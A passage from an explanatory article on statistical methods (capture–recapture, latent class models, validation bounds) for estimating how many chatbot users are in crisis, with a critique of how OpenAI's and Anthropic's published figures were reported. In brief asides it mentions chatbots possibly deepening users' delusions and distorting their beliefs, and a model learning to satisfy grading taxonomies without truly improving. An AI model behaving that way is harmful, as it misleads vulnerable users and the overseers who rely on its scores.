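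### Three lists and log-linear models

Adding a third list seems to make the dependence measurable. Each listed case then falls into one of seven groups according to which lists contain it, such as the first and third but not the second. Cases on no list form an eighth group. A log-linear model predicts the logarithm of the number of cases in each group from a constant, a term for each list, and interaction terms for lists that tend to catch the same cases.

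The full model has eight coefficients, but there are only seven counts to estimate them from: the coefficients are the constant, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. Analysts usually set the three-way term to zero, which assumes that the association between any two lists is the same among cases the third list caught as among cases it missed. Nobody can check this assumption, because that would require knowing how many cases no list found. Jones and colleagues quote the statistician Richard Cormack, who called the assumption an "act of faith".

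They illustrate the problem with 192,551 people in England who appeared in 2009–2010 on at least one of three lists of problem drug users, drawn from treatment services, arrests for drug possession and probation. Four models with different interaction terms fit the seven counts perfectly:

| Interaction left out of the model | Estimated problem drug users in England |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation | 288,000 |
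| Arrest and probation | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest | 404,000 |
| All three lists together | 927,000 |

The 95% intervals of these estimates don't overlap. Researchers would conventionally choose the estimate in the last row, but it is more than three times the previously published one and would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15–64 used heroin or crack cocaine. Experts consider that infeasible. Adding prison records as a fourth list made the problem worse, as the best-fitting model then gave a total of 1.6 million.

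Nobody knows the true number in the English data, but Jones and colleagues also simulated three lists from a population of 200,000, in which cases on one list were referred to another. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed one of these simulated datasets and found that models that all fit perfectly gave estimates from about 153,000 to 877,000. The usual procedure would choose a model that gives 306,540. The closest estimate, 199,910, came from the worst-fitting of the standard models, which assumes that all the lists are independent. They were not, so the estimate was close only by coincidence.

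So a good fit is no reason to trust a capture–recapture estimate. Statistical criteria compare models by how well they reproduce the cases that were found, but the analyst needs to estimate how many were missed. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting from what is known about how each list works and showing how the estimate changes under different assumptions. For a crisis count, the analyst would publish a table like the one for φ above and justify the range of values it covers.

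### Using a random sample as one list

A lab can guarantee independence by drawing one of the lists at random. If every user-week has the same chance of selection whether or not the classifier flagged it, φ is 1 by design. Robert Lyles and other researchers call this random sample the "anchor stream". The other list doesn't have to be representative. It can also consist only of positive cases, which *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) treats as the most common situation.

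*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives the conditions for combining a random sample with another list. The random selection must not influence who gets onto the other list or depend on who is already there. The researchers must record both negative and positive results and link them to individuals. Nearly everyone selected must agree to take part, and the test must be error-free, though this last condition can be relaxed. For a crisis count, the lab should draw the sample after the week has ended and hide the classifier's flags from the labellers.

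Suppose labellers read 20,000 random user-weeks from the hypothetical million. They should find about 20 of the 1,000 episodes, and about 12 of those will be among the classifier's 600 confirmed cases. The estimate is 600 × 20/12 = 1,000. Chapman's version gives 970, with a 95% interval of roughly 660 to 1,280. The random sample alone would also give 1,000, but with an interval of about 560 to 1,440. Adding the classifier's list narrows the interval by almost 30%.

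This design also works for the veiled cases, as long as labellers can recognise them. If 1,000 veiled episodes are added to the original 1,000, the sample will contain about 40 episodes, of which 12 will still be on the classifier's list. The estimate is then 600 × 40/12 = 2,000, which is the true total.

If the lab knows the total number of user-weeks, it can get almost the same answer without capture–recapture. It keeps the 600 confirmed cases and uses the sample only to estimate how many episodes the list missed. Labellers found eight such episodes in the sample, which represent about 400 overall. This is the weighted estimate from a stratified sample in which every flagged user-week is labelled.

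The published examples involve much more common conditions. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports that even a small anchor stream can give much more precise estimates than classical capture–recapture. But the worked example in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) has 100 cases in a population of 1,000, so a random sample of 100 people contains about ten cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding ten cases takes about 10,000 labels.

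### Latent class models

Latent class models can estimate prevalence without anyone confirming the cases. They assume that each user-week belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, episode or no episode, and that each detector has its own sensitivity and false positive rate. Fitting them gives the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of flags occurs, including the number of user-weeks with no flags.

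#### How many detectors are enough

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, work out when this is possible. Using R detectors in one population leaves 2R + 1 unknowns, which are R sensitivities, R false positive rates and one prevalence. The detectors can produce 2ᴿ combinations of flags. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so the data provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers.

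| Detectors | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two detectors in one population are therefore not enough. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports fitting the model to 93 samples from foot wounds. With two tests, the result depended on the software's starting values, and the researchers rightly didn't interpret it. They got a usable fit after adding a third test.

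Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to use only two tests. They apply both tests to two populations with different prevalences and assume that each test's error rates are the same in both populations. This leaves six unknowns (two sensitivities, two false positive rates and two prevalences), and each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. If the error rates could differ between populations, there would be ten unknowns and still only six numbers.

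A lab might use adults and teenagers as its two populations, but it is doubtful that each detector would have the same error rates in both. Suppose the true rates of episodes are 0.1% for adults and 0.3% for teenagers, and one detector catches 60% of episodes and the other 40%, in both groups. Both detectors have a false positive rate of 0.02% for adults and 0.05% for teenagers, who write more fiction. Hui and Walter's method then gives about 0.17% for adults and 0.52% for teenagers. Both estimates are about 70% too high, even though the model fits the data perfectly.

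Every version of the method described so far also assumes that the detectors are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether a user-week contains an episode, learning that one detector flagged it doesn't change the probability that another did.

In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men and none saw it in 1,513. The model gives an estimated prevalence of 5.4%, compared with 4.5% if the majority reading is always taken as correct, and estimated detection rates of 77%, 64% and 75% for the three radiologists. The standard error of the prevalence is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%. Walter and Irwig add that the results are consistent with two of the radiologists making the same mistakes.

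#### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The most common way to fit such a model dates from 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used it on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. For a crisis count, it works like this:

1. Give each user-week a provisional probability of containing an episode, such as the share of detectors that flagged it.
2. Average these probabilities to estimate the prevalence. Treat them as fractional labels to estimate each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. A user-week with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an episode and 0.3 of a non-episode.
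3. Use the new prevalence and error rates to recalculate each user-week's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities almost stop changing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which runs the algorithm on the verdicts of language models, stops when no probability changes by more than one in ten million, or after 200 rounds.
5. Take the average of the final probabilities as the prevalence.

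Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

probability = θA / [θA + (1 − θ)B]

A is the chance of seeing this combination of flags if the user-week contains an episode, and B is the chance if it doesn't. Under conditional independence, A and B are each a product with one factor per detector. For A, the factor is r if the detector flagged the user-week and 1 − r if it didn't. For B, the factor is f or 1 − f in the same two cases.

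In the hypothetical service, the classifier catches 60% of episodes, the language model 40% and family reports 10%. Their false positive rates are 0.02%, 0.02% and 0.005%. With a prevalence of 0.1%, step 3 gives these probabilities:

| Flagged by | Probability of an episode |
|---|---|
| Classifier and language model | 99.98% |
| Classifier only | 62% |
| Nobody | 0.02% |

Each user-week in the last row has only about a 0.02% probability of containing an episode, but there are almost 999,000 of them, so they add to the total 216 episodes that neither detector found. The 99.98% probability in the first row depends heavily on conditional independence. If the detectors' errors are independent, they will almost never both be wrong about the same user-week, so two flags make an episode nearly certain. However, a novelist who triggers both detectors would also be assigned a probability of 99.98%.

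The equations have a second solution in which the two classes are swapped and every detector is nearly always wrong. An analyst avoids it by requiring each detector's sensitivity to exceed its false positive rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that this is a weaker requirement than the accuracy above 50% that majority voting needs. A detector that catches 10% of episodes and has a lower false positive rate is therefore still useful in a latent class model, though it would make a majority vote worse.

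#### What the hidden class means

The algorithm does not use the written definition of an episode. It finds a group of user-weeks that the detectors tend to flag together, and the analyst labels them episodes. If all the detectors flag passive thoughts of death almost as readily as explicit plans, the estimate will be close to the combined prevalence of the two.

Distress also comes in degrees, but the Dawid–Skene model assumes separate classes. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining language models' ratings, finds that when the true quality is continuous, the estimates converge on whichever class model is closest to the data, even though none is correct. A lab could therefore end up with a precise boundary between episode and no episode that differs from the one in its definition.

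### Different prevalences with the same fit

Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong kind of dependence between tests can bias the estimates of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which assumption is wrong.

Suppose we run three classifiers on one million user-weeks, of which 1,000 contain an episode. Another 1,000 contain fiction that each classifier flags exactly as often as it flags real episodes. A model that assumes independent errors will give an estimate of 2,000 episodes, or 0.2% of user-weeks. A model that allows for a small group of lookalikes can give an estimate of 1,000 episodes and 1,000 lookalikes. Both models predict the same number of user-weeks for every combination of flags, so no test of fit can distinguish them, even with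 ten million more user-weeks.

With more detectors, analysts can fit more realistic models. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* combines four algorithms that search hospital records for pneumonia. Four detectors provide 15 numbers for estimating nine unknowns, and the researchers used some of the surplus to allow for related errors in particular pairs, such as the algorithms based on diagnostic codes and on radiology. But the analyst still has to choose which pairs. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart statistically, although they lead to substantially different estimates.

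Labels help much more than extra detectors. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd's follow-up work found that if a small percentage of cases have a gold-standard result, the estimated error rates no longer depend much on how the detectors' errors are assumed to depend on each other. In the fiction example, labellers who read 100 of the user-weeks that two or more classifiers flagged would find that about half were stories, but they would not learn how many episodes every classifier missed.

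### Language models make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is a poor approximation for several language models that read the same conversation, though it might be tolerable for a blood test and an X-ray.

Kim and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, both in their comparison of 71 models and among 349 models on another leaderboard. When two models on the second leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The overlap was even greater in a 2026 benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the benchmark's questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

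These percentages can't be applied directly to crisis flags. With a yes-or-no label, two wrong detectors always give the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same user-weeks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of overlap for nine models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

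The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli divided the number of judges by the design effect, as for messages clustered by user, to find how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. Nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 0.39 × 8) = 2.2 votes, and with this correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene algorithm and votes weighted by accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The items were deliberately varied in how much people disagreed about them, so errors on explicit statements of suicidal intent may overlap less.

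#### The effect on capture–recapture

If the detectors tend to miss the same episodes, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the classifier and the language model catch 600 and 400 of 1,000 episodes, but their misses have a correlation of 0.39. The overlap rises from the 240 expected with independent misses to about 334, and the estimate falls from 1,000 to about 720. The two lists together contain 666 different cases, so the lab could conclude that it had found nearly all the episodes when it had missed a third of them.

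#### The effect on latent class models

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) includes a dataset that lets us check a latent class model against a known answer. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each judged whether 1,000 chatbot responses were toxic, and experts had determined that 65% were. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply 4.5%. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with 0.3% expected under independence.

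Chen and colleagues publish how often each combination of answers occurred, which is enough to fit the three-detector model with independent errors. It fits the data exactly and gives these results:

| | According to experts | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses | 65% | 51% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 | 80% | 97% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 87% |
| Sensitivity of Claude-2 | 35% | 43% |

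The sample size of 1,000 can't explain an error this large. The latent class model treats toxic responses that all three models missed as harmless, so it understates the prevalence and overstates every model's accuracy. These models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the problem may remain because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

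At a prevalence of 0.1%, shared false alarms could easily affect the estimate more than shared misses, and the estimate would then be too high. If all the classifiers wrongly flag the same one user-week in 1,000, there are as many of these false alarms as real episodes.

#### Bounds without independence

Chen and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if errors can depend on one another in any way, the flags alone are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. This is because each combination of flags could be exactly as common among episodes as among other user-weeks, in which case the flags carry no information about prevalence. Assuming that episodes attract at least as many flags as other user-weeks doesn't rule this out, since both could attract the same number.

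This is an extreme case, and nobody thinks that crisis classifiers are uninformative. But it shows that the information has to come from outside knowledge of the detectors' accuracy. If a validation study establishes that a detector's sensitivity is at least r₀ and its false positive rate is at most f₀, then for an apparent prevalence a,

(a − f₀)/(1 − f₀) ≤ θ ≤ a/r₀

If a detector flags 0.15% of conversations, has a sensitivity of at least 60% and has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the true prevalence is between 0.05% and 0.25%. When several detectors each give a range like this, the analyst can combine them by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. This works even if the detectors' errors are correlated, but the validation results must hold for the current population.

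A lab that wants to use these bounds should store each detector's answer separately. In the toxicity data, bounds based on each model's answers ran from 47% to 74%. Bounds based only on the number of positive votes were wider, from 31% to 79%, because a count leaves no way to give more weight to the most accurate model.

### Applications to chatbot logs

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture or latent class estimate of crisis episodes in chatbot conversations. The nearest application is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which counts the actions of AI agents instead of users in crisis. A separate ledger recorded every action, so the true count is known.

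In the main experiment, Theodoro interrupted the components that deliver two kinds of activity log, so that both lost records at the same time. A 95% interval based on those two logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. After Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, the interval contained the truth in 269. (Another 23 runs were set aside because of technical problems. Counting all of them as failures gives 269 out of 300.)

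Two classifiers that read the same text resemble the two activity logs, because both can miss the same veiled message. A report from a relative is more like the record of changes, because it is a different kind of evidence. The analogy is limited because many crisis flags are false, while the logs in the experiment recorded real actions. A lab could also easily miss half of its episodes, while about 7% of actions were missing from every log.

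In Theodoro's simulations, the method also gave little warning when it failed. When a fifth more records went missing for actions that the end-of-run record could not show, the share of intervals containing the true value fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before. In another simulation, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced that share from 95% to 40%.

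Theodoro cites an attempt to count labelling errors by applying capture–recapture to language-model judges. The resulting intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Capture–recapture with two lists | Confirmed cases, exact matching, no referrals between lists, and evidence that the lists are close to independent |
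| Log-linear model with three or more lists | Confirmed cases, exact matching, and outside knowledge of how the lists depend on one another |
| Confirmed list plus a random sample | Access to all user-weeks, and enough labels to find at least a few dozen episodes |
| Latent class model, two detectors | Two populations with different prevalences and the same error rates, and independent errors |
| Latent class model, three or more detectors | Independent errors, or some reference labels to check how they depend on one another |
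| Bounds from validated error rates | A recent validation on the same population |

A lab that can read a sample of its own conversations should put its effort into labeling randomly chosen ones. The detectors can still help by dividing the user-weeks into groups for sampling: those flagged by several detectors, by one, and by none. The lab can then use the labels to measure how reliable each combination of flags is, without assuming anything about how the detectors' errors are related.

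Capture–recapture makes more sense for someone who can't draw a random sample, such as a researcher with one list of cases from hospitals and another from a helpline. The researcher should report the estimate with a range of values for φ. If they can argue that φ is between 0.8 and 1.3, the lists of 600 and 400 give a total between 920 and 1,120, before sampling error. If they can only argue that φ is between 1 and 3, the total could be between 1,000 and 1,800.

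Labelling 20,000 randomly sampled user-weeks would take one person about ten months at five minutes each. Combined with the classifier's confirmed cases, those labels would give an interval of roughly 660 to 1,280. This interval is also wide, but labelling more user-weeks will narrow it. With capture–recapture, adding more cases to the same two lists does not reduce the uncertainty about φ.

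## What a published weekly figure supports

Most people see only the final percentage, such as OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If the method behind it is sound, the figure roughly measures how many users write text that meets OpenAI's definition.

The accuracy of the 0.15% figure depends on error rates that OpenAI did not publish. If 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, then under the error limits assumed in the earlier example, the true share is between 0.05% and 0.25%, or 400,000 to 2 million of 800 million users. That range is wide, but it excludes shares as low as one user in 100,000 or as high as one in 20. If the false positive rate could be as high as 0.15%, though, the true share could be zero.

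### From a percentage to a number of people

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* did the same multiplication as The Decoder and got the same head counts, 560,000 and 1.2 million. The arithmetic is correct, and The Decoder also reported OpenAI's caveats.

A count of accounts with certain text doesn't establish how many people are in a certain state of mind, but the headline of the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* treats it as if it did. The article also reports that 1.2 million users talk about suicidal ideation, which is a broader category than the suicidal planning or intent in OpenAI's user figure.

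To estimate how many users are suicidal, an analyst would need two more numbers:

suicidal users = flagged users × share of flagged users who are suicidal / share of suicidal users who are flagged

The last share is low if many suicidal people never mention being suicidal to the chatbot, or if the classifier misses those who do. The next table starts from 1.2 million flagged users and uses some invented values.

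| Flagged users who are suicidal | Suicidal users who are flagged | Suicidal users |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8 million |

Nobody has published either share for ChatGPT, so 1.2 million could be too high or too low.

Some outlets also misreported what the percentages measured. In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, Landymore wrote that 2.4 million people confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, twice the number that 0.15% gives. Landymore probably added the 0.15% for emotional reliance to the 0.15% for suicide, but someone can be attached to a chatbot without being suicidal. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covers only psychosis and mania.

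DIGIT wrongly reported OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations. If every conversation had ten messages, the share of conversations with a flagged message could be anywhere from 0.05%, if every message in them was flagged, to 0.5%, if each had only one flagged message. Applying the message percentage to users would also be wrong. It would give 400,000 people, a third of the number from the user percentage, even though the message figure uses the broader definition.

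The estimated number of people also rises as ChatGPT gains users, even without a new percentage. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. Applying the October 2025 percentage to one billion users would give 1.5 million people.

### Diagnosis and harm

OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who show "possible signs" of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, not the share who have a psychotic disorder. A diagnosis depends on how the person is functioning, how long the symptoms have lasted and whether drugs or an illness could explain them. A week of chats may contain none of this information, and someone with a diagnosed psychotic disorder may show no sign of it in those chats.

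The percentages also can't show whether the chatbot caused any of the episodes. A caption in Landymore's article calls them perhaps the clearest insight yet into episodes of "AI psychosis" that ChatGPT is causing. But a conversation would be flagged the same way whether the user was already in crisis and went to the chatbot for help or the chatbot made a mild problem worse. A chatbot that helped people could even have a higher rate than a harmful one, because more people in crisis would confide in it.

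Researchers described in Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect its effect resembles what clinicians have long seen in psychiatric patients whose delusions deepen after long periods with online content that affirms them. They think a chatbot's personalised feedback makes the effect stronger. Deepening someone's delusions would still be serious harm, but showing that chatbots do this would require following people over time or running experiments.

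OpenAI could run one such experiment by randomly assigning users to two versions of its model and counting episodes in each group. If the rate were 0.15% with one version, OpenAI would need about one million users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative difference. Labellers would also have to make mistakes at the same rates in both groups, which is easier if they can't tell which version each user had. The result would show whether one version leads to more episodes than the other, but not how users would have fared without a chatbot.

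### Comparisons with surveys

Platformer mentions, as background, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This survey figure can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, even though it is 84 times as large. It covers thoughts in one age group in one country over a year, while OpenAI's figure covers written signs of planning or intent among ChatGPT users worldwide in one week.

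The difference in period alone could explain much of the gap. If each of these young people had such thoughts in four weeks of the year, the average weekly share would be about 1%, and the ratio would fall from 84 to about 6. The remaining gap could easily come from the difference between thinking about suicide and writing about a plan.

Surveys of chatbot use raise the same problem. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*) surveyed 181 Belgian psychology students and found that 73 (40%) had used an AI chatbot for mental health support at least once. Most of the 73 did so rarely, and only seven (about 4% of all 181) did so weekly. OpenAI's study of general usage found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. Both figures can be true because a large share of people can each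 have a few such conversations among hundreds of others.

Even two surveys can be hard to compare. Bernaerts and colleagues cite one American study that found 24% of adults had used language models for mental health support, and another that found 35% used AI tools for it at least once a week. The two figures can't both be true of the same population at the same time if "mental health support" means the same thing in each study. An analyst checking a chatbot figure against a survey could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which survey they chose.

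### From a week to a year

A weekly rate of 0.15% doesn't determine what share of users have an episode in a year. If the same people use the service every week and the rate stays constant, the yearly share is 52 times the weekly rate, divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person has an episode.

| Average weeks with an episode, per affected person | Share of users affected in the year | People, out of 800 million |
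|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 0.78% | 6.2 million |
| 4 | 1.95% | 15.6 million |
| 1 | 7.8% | 62.4 million |

If each week's cases were an independent random draw from all users, a few people would be drawn more than once, and the yearly share would be 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52, or about 7.5%. The actual share is probably well below that, since someone in crisis one week is more likely than others to be in crisis the next. But the weekly figure is compatible with the whole range.

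A lab could find the yearly share by counting the distinct accounts with at least one episode. False positives would matter more than in a weekly count. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of users each week, chosen at random, it will wrongly flag about 2.6% of users at least once in a year. If it keeps flagging the same users, such as novelists, the share could stay close to 0.05%.

Some real users are also active in more weeks than others, and a weekly percentage gives them more weight. If half of a service's accounts are active every week and the other half in only four weeks of the year, the regular users supply 93% of the user-weeks. An average of the weekly figures therefore mostly describes regular users, and a person who opens the app only in a crisis barely affects it.

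### Change over time

A second weekly figure does not necessarily measure progress. Sampling error is the smaller obstacle to reading it that way, because a random sample of one million user-weeks at a rate of 0.15% contains about 1,500 positives, which gives a standard error of only about 2.6% of the figure.

A small change in the classifier's error rate can change the apparent prevalence even when the true prevalence stays the same. In the earlier example with a true prevalence of 0.05%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.10%, the apparent prevalence was 0.14%. If the false positive rate rises to 0.11%, or about one more mistake per 10,000 users, the apparent prevalence rises by about 7%, to 0.15%. Collecting a larger sample of flags would make the estimate of this false increase more precise but would not remove the error.

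Correcting both figures with the old rate of 0.10% makes this worse by turning an apparent 7% rise into a corrected 25% rise. Labelling flags from both periods could reveal the problem, because precision would drop from 28.6% to 26.7%. But an analyst would need about 8,600 labelled flags from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

#### What else can move the figure

A lab's weekly figure can rise because its taxonomy changed, even if its users did not. If the lab starts counting passive wishes to die along with explicit plans, and these add another 0.10% of users, its figure goes from 0.15% to 0.25%. OpenAI plans to keep refining its taxonomies, which is good for users but makes its figures harder to compare over time.

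A new classifier can find episodes that the old one missed. If sensitivity rises from 60% to 80% and nothing else changes, correct flags increase by a third. Crisis episodes can therefore appear to become more common when a lab improves its detection, or less common when it neglects its classifier.

The mix of users can also change. Suppose a service grows from 800 million to one billion weekly users. The rate among the original users stays at 0.15%, but only 0.05% of the new users have an episode. Reports of a fall and of a rise would then both be accurate, because the overall rate drops 13%, from 0.15% to 0.13%, while the number of people affected grows 8%, from 1.2 million to 1.3 million.

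Finally, a new version of the chatbot can change what people write. If it starts asking distressed users whether they are thinking of suicide, more of them will say so explicitly, and the count will rise because the chatbot has responded well. A colder model might lower the count by driving the same people away.

Sharma and colleagues ran into several of these problems in their study of Claude. In conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common. The rise was most noticeable after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute it to those models, because different people may have begun to send feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. They are right to be cautious, since users choose which conversations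 to submit and the feedback therefore isn't a probability sample of Claude's traffic in any month.

#### Running two versions side by side

When a lab changes its taxonomy or classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same user-weeks for a while. Suppose the old version gives 0.15% in June. In July, the lab runs both, and the old version gives 0.16% while the new one gives 0.20%.

| Comparison | Change |
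|---|---|
| Old version in June to new version in July | +33% |
| Old version in June to old version in July | +7% |
| Old version to new version, both in July | +25% |

A reader would see a 33% rise without the overlap. The overlap lets the lab attribute most of it to the new version and 7% to everything else.

To continue the old series, the lab could multiply June's figure by 1.25 to get 0.19%. This assumes that the new version finds 25% more cases in any month. If its extra flags are mostly false alarms that occur at a constant rate, adding 0.04 percentage points is more accurate. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but they would differ more if the old rate had doubled. Labellers can find out which assumption holds by reading the user-weeks that only one version flagged, since these account for the whole difference between the versions.

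A lab that still has a sample of conversations from June can run the new version of the classifier on them. This is better than any adjustment, though it may conflict with promises to delete data.

Even with an overlap, the lab still needs fresh labels in both months, because the old classifier's false positive rate may have changed between June and July. To adjust for changes in the mix of users, it can calculate rates separately by age group, country and length of membership, then combine them using the same weights each month. Only a randomised comparison can separate the effect of a new chatbot version from everything else that happened after its release.

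### OpenAI's 65–80% fall in bad replies

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated that its model gave replies that did not fully comply with its taxonomies less often than the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The estimated fall was 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI measured this in real conversations, but the post does not give the rates before and after or the number of replies graded.

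A 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size. If OpenAI had graded 200 replies from each version and found 40 bad ones and then 14, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about 38% to 80%.

The fall could also reflect a change in which conversations the system selects. Suppose that in August it picks out 1,000 difficult conversations, and the chatbot responds badly in 200 of them. In October, a more sensitive system picks out 1,000 similar conversations, with 200 bad replies again, plus 1,000 milder ones in which the chatbot always responds well. The rate of bad replies falls from 20% to 10%, although the chatbot hasn't improved. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to use the same selection system, grading taxonomy and grader for both periods. It may have done so, but it didn't report this in the post.

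OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, so the model can learn to satisfy them without improving as much by other standards. Clinicians' judgement is therefore a useful check. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the model than from GPT-4o. This agrees with the direction of the claim, but the sizes aren't comparable because GPT-4o is an older model and the conversations were chosen to be challenging.

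The automated tests come closer to a side-by-side comparison, because OpenAI reported scores for both versions of GPT-5 on each set of more than 1,000 conversations. Converting compliance into failures gives these results:

| Category | Failures, previous GPT-5 | Failures, new GPT-5 | Fall in tests | Fall in real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
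| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, which may exaggerate them. For example, two equally good models might each fail independently in 10% of conversations. If a tester collects only conversations where the first model failed, that model scores 0% and the second scores 90%. OpenAI didn't specify which model's failures, if any, guided the selection.

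Better evidence that replies have improved came in August 2026 from Transluce, an AI evaluation group. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants that several companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still responded poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. These results support OpenAI's claim that replies improved, but they don't confirm the 65–80% figure or show how many users are in crisis.

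### Why Anthropic's figures can't be ranked against OpenAI's

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures on three related subjects. The earliest are in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The paper classified 2.9% of conversations as "affective", meaning that people talked to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as to get relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts and removed those devoted to creating content, such as stories and blog posts. It sorted the conversations with Clio, a tool that uses language models to classify and summarise conversations without showing them to staff.

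Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching, so 2.9% is not a crisis rate. Anthropic checked its method on conversations from users who had agreed to share their feedback, and noted that the human validators also struggled to separate the categories cleanly. It didn't analyse individual users, so the 2.9% can't be converted into a share of users.

The figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's later work. Bernaerts and colleagues cite a study of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 in which roughly 6% involved personal guidance, defined as seeking information and perspective on what to do next. More than a quarter of that guidance was about health and wellness. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show a doubling in about a year, even though the later one is about twice as high.

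Anthropic's December 2025 post on user well-being reports how well Claude replied in tests but doesn't estimate how many users are in crisis. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. The post also describes a classifier that shows users a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Including fiction makes sense for a banner, but if Anthropic published the share of users who see it, that figure would also count users engaged in such fiction.

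The closest thing to a crisis figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations between 12 and 19 December 2025. The next table compares the publications.

| Publication | Main figure | Detector | Published validation | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent | Not described in detail | No error rates | User-week |
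| Anthropic, affective use, June 2025 | 2.9% affective | Language models, through Clio | Conversations shared as feedback | Conversation |
| Anthropic, user well-being, December 2025 | No prevalence figure | Classifier that triggers a banner | Tests of replies, not of prevalence | Test message or scenario |
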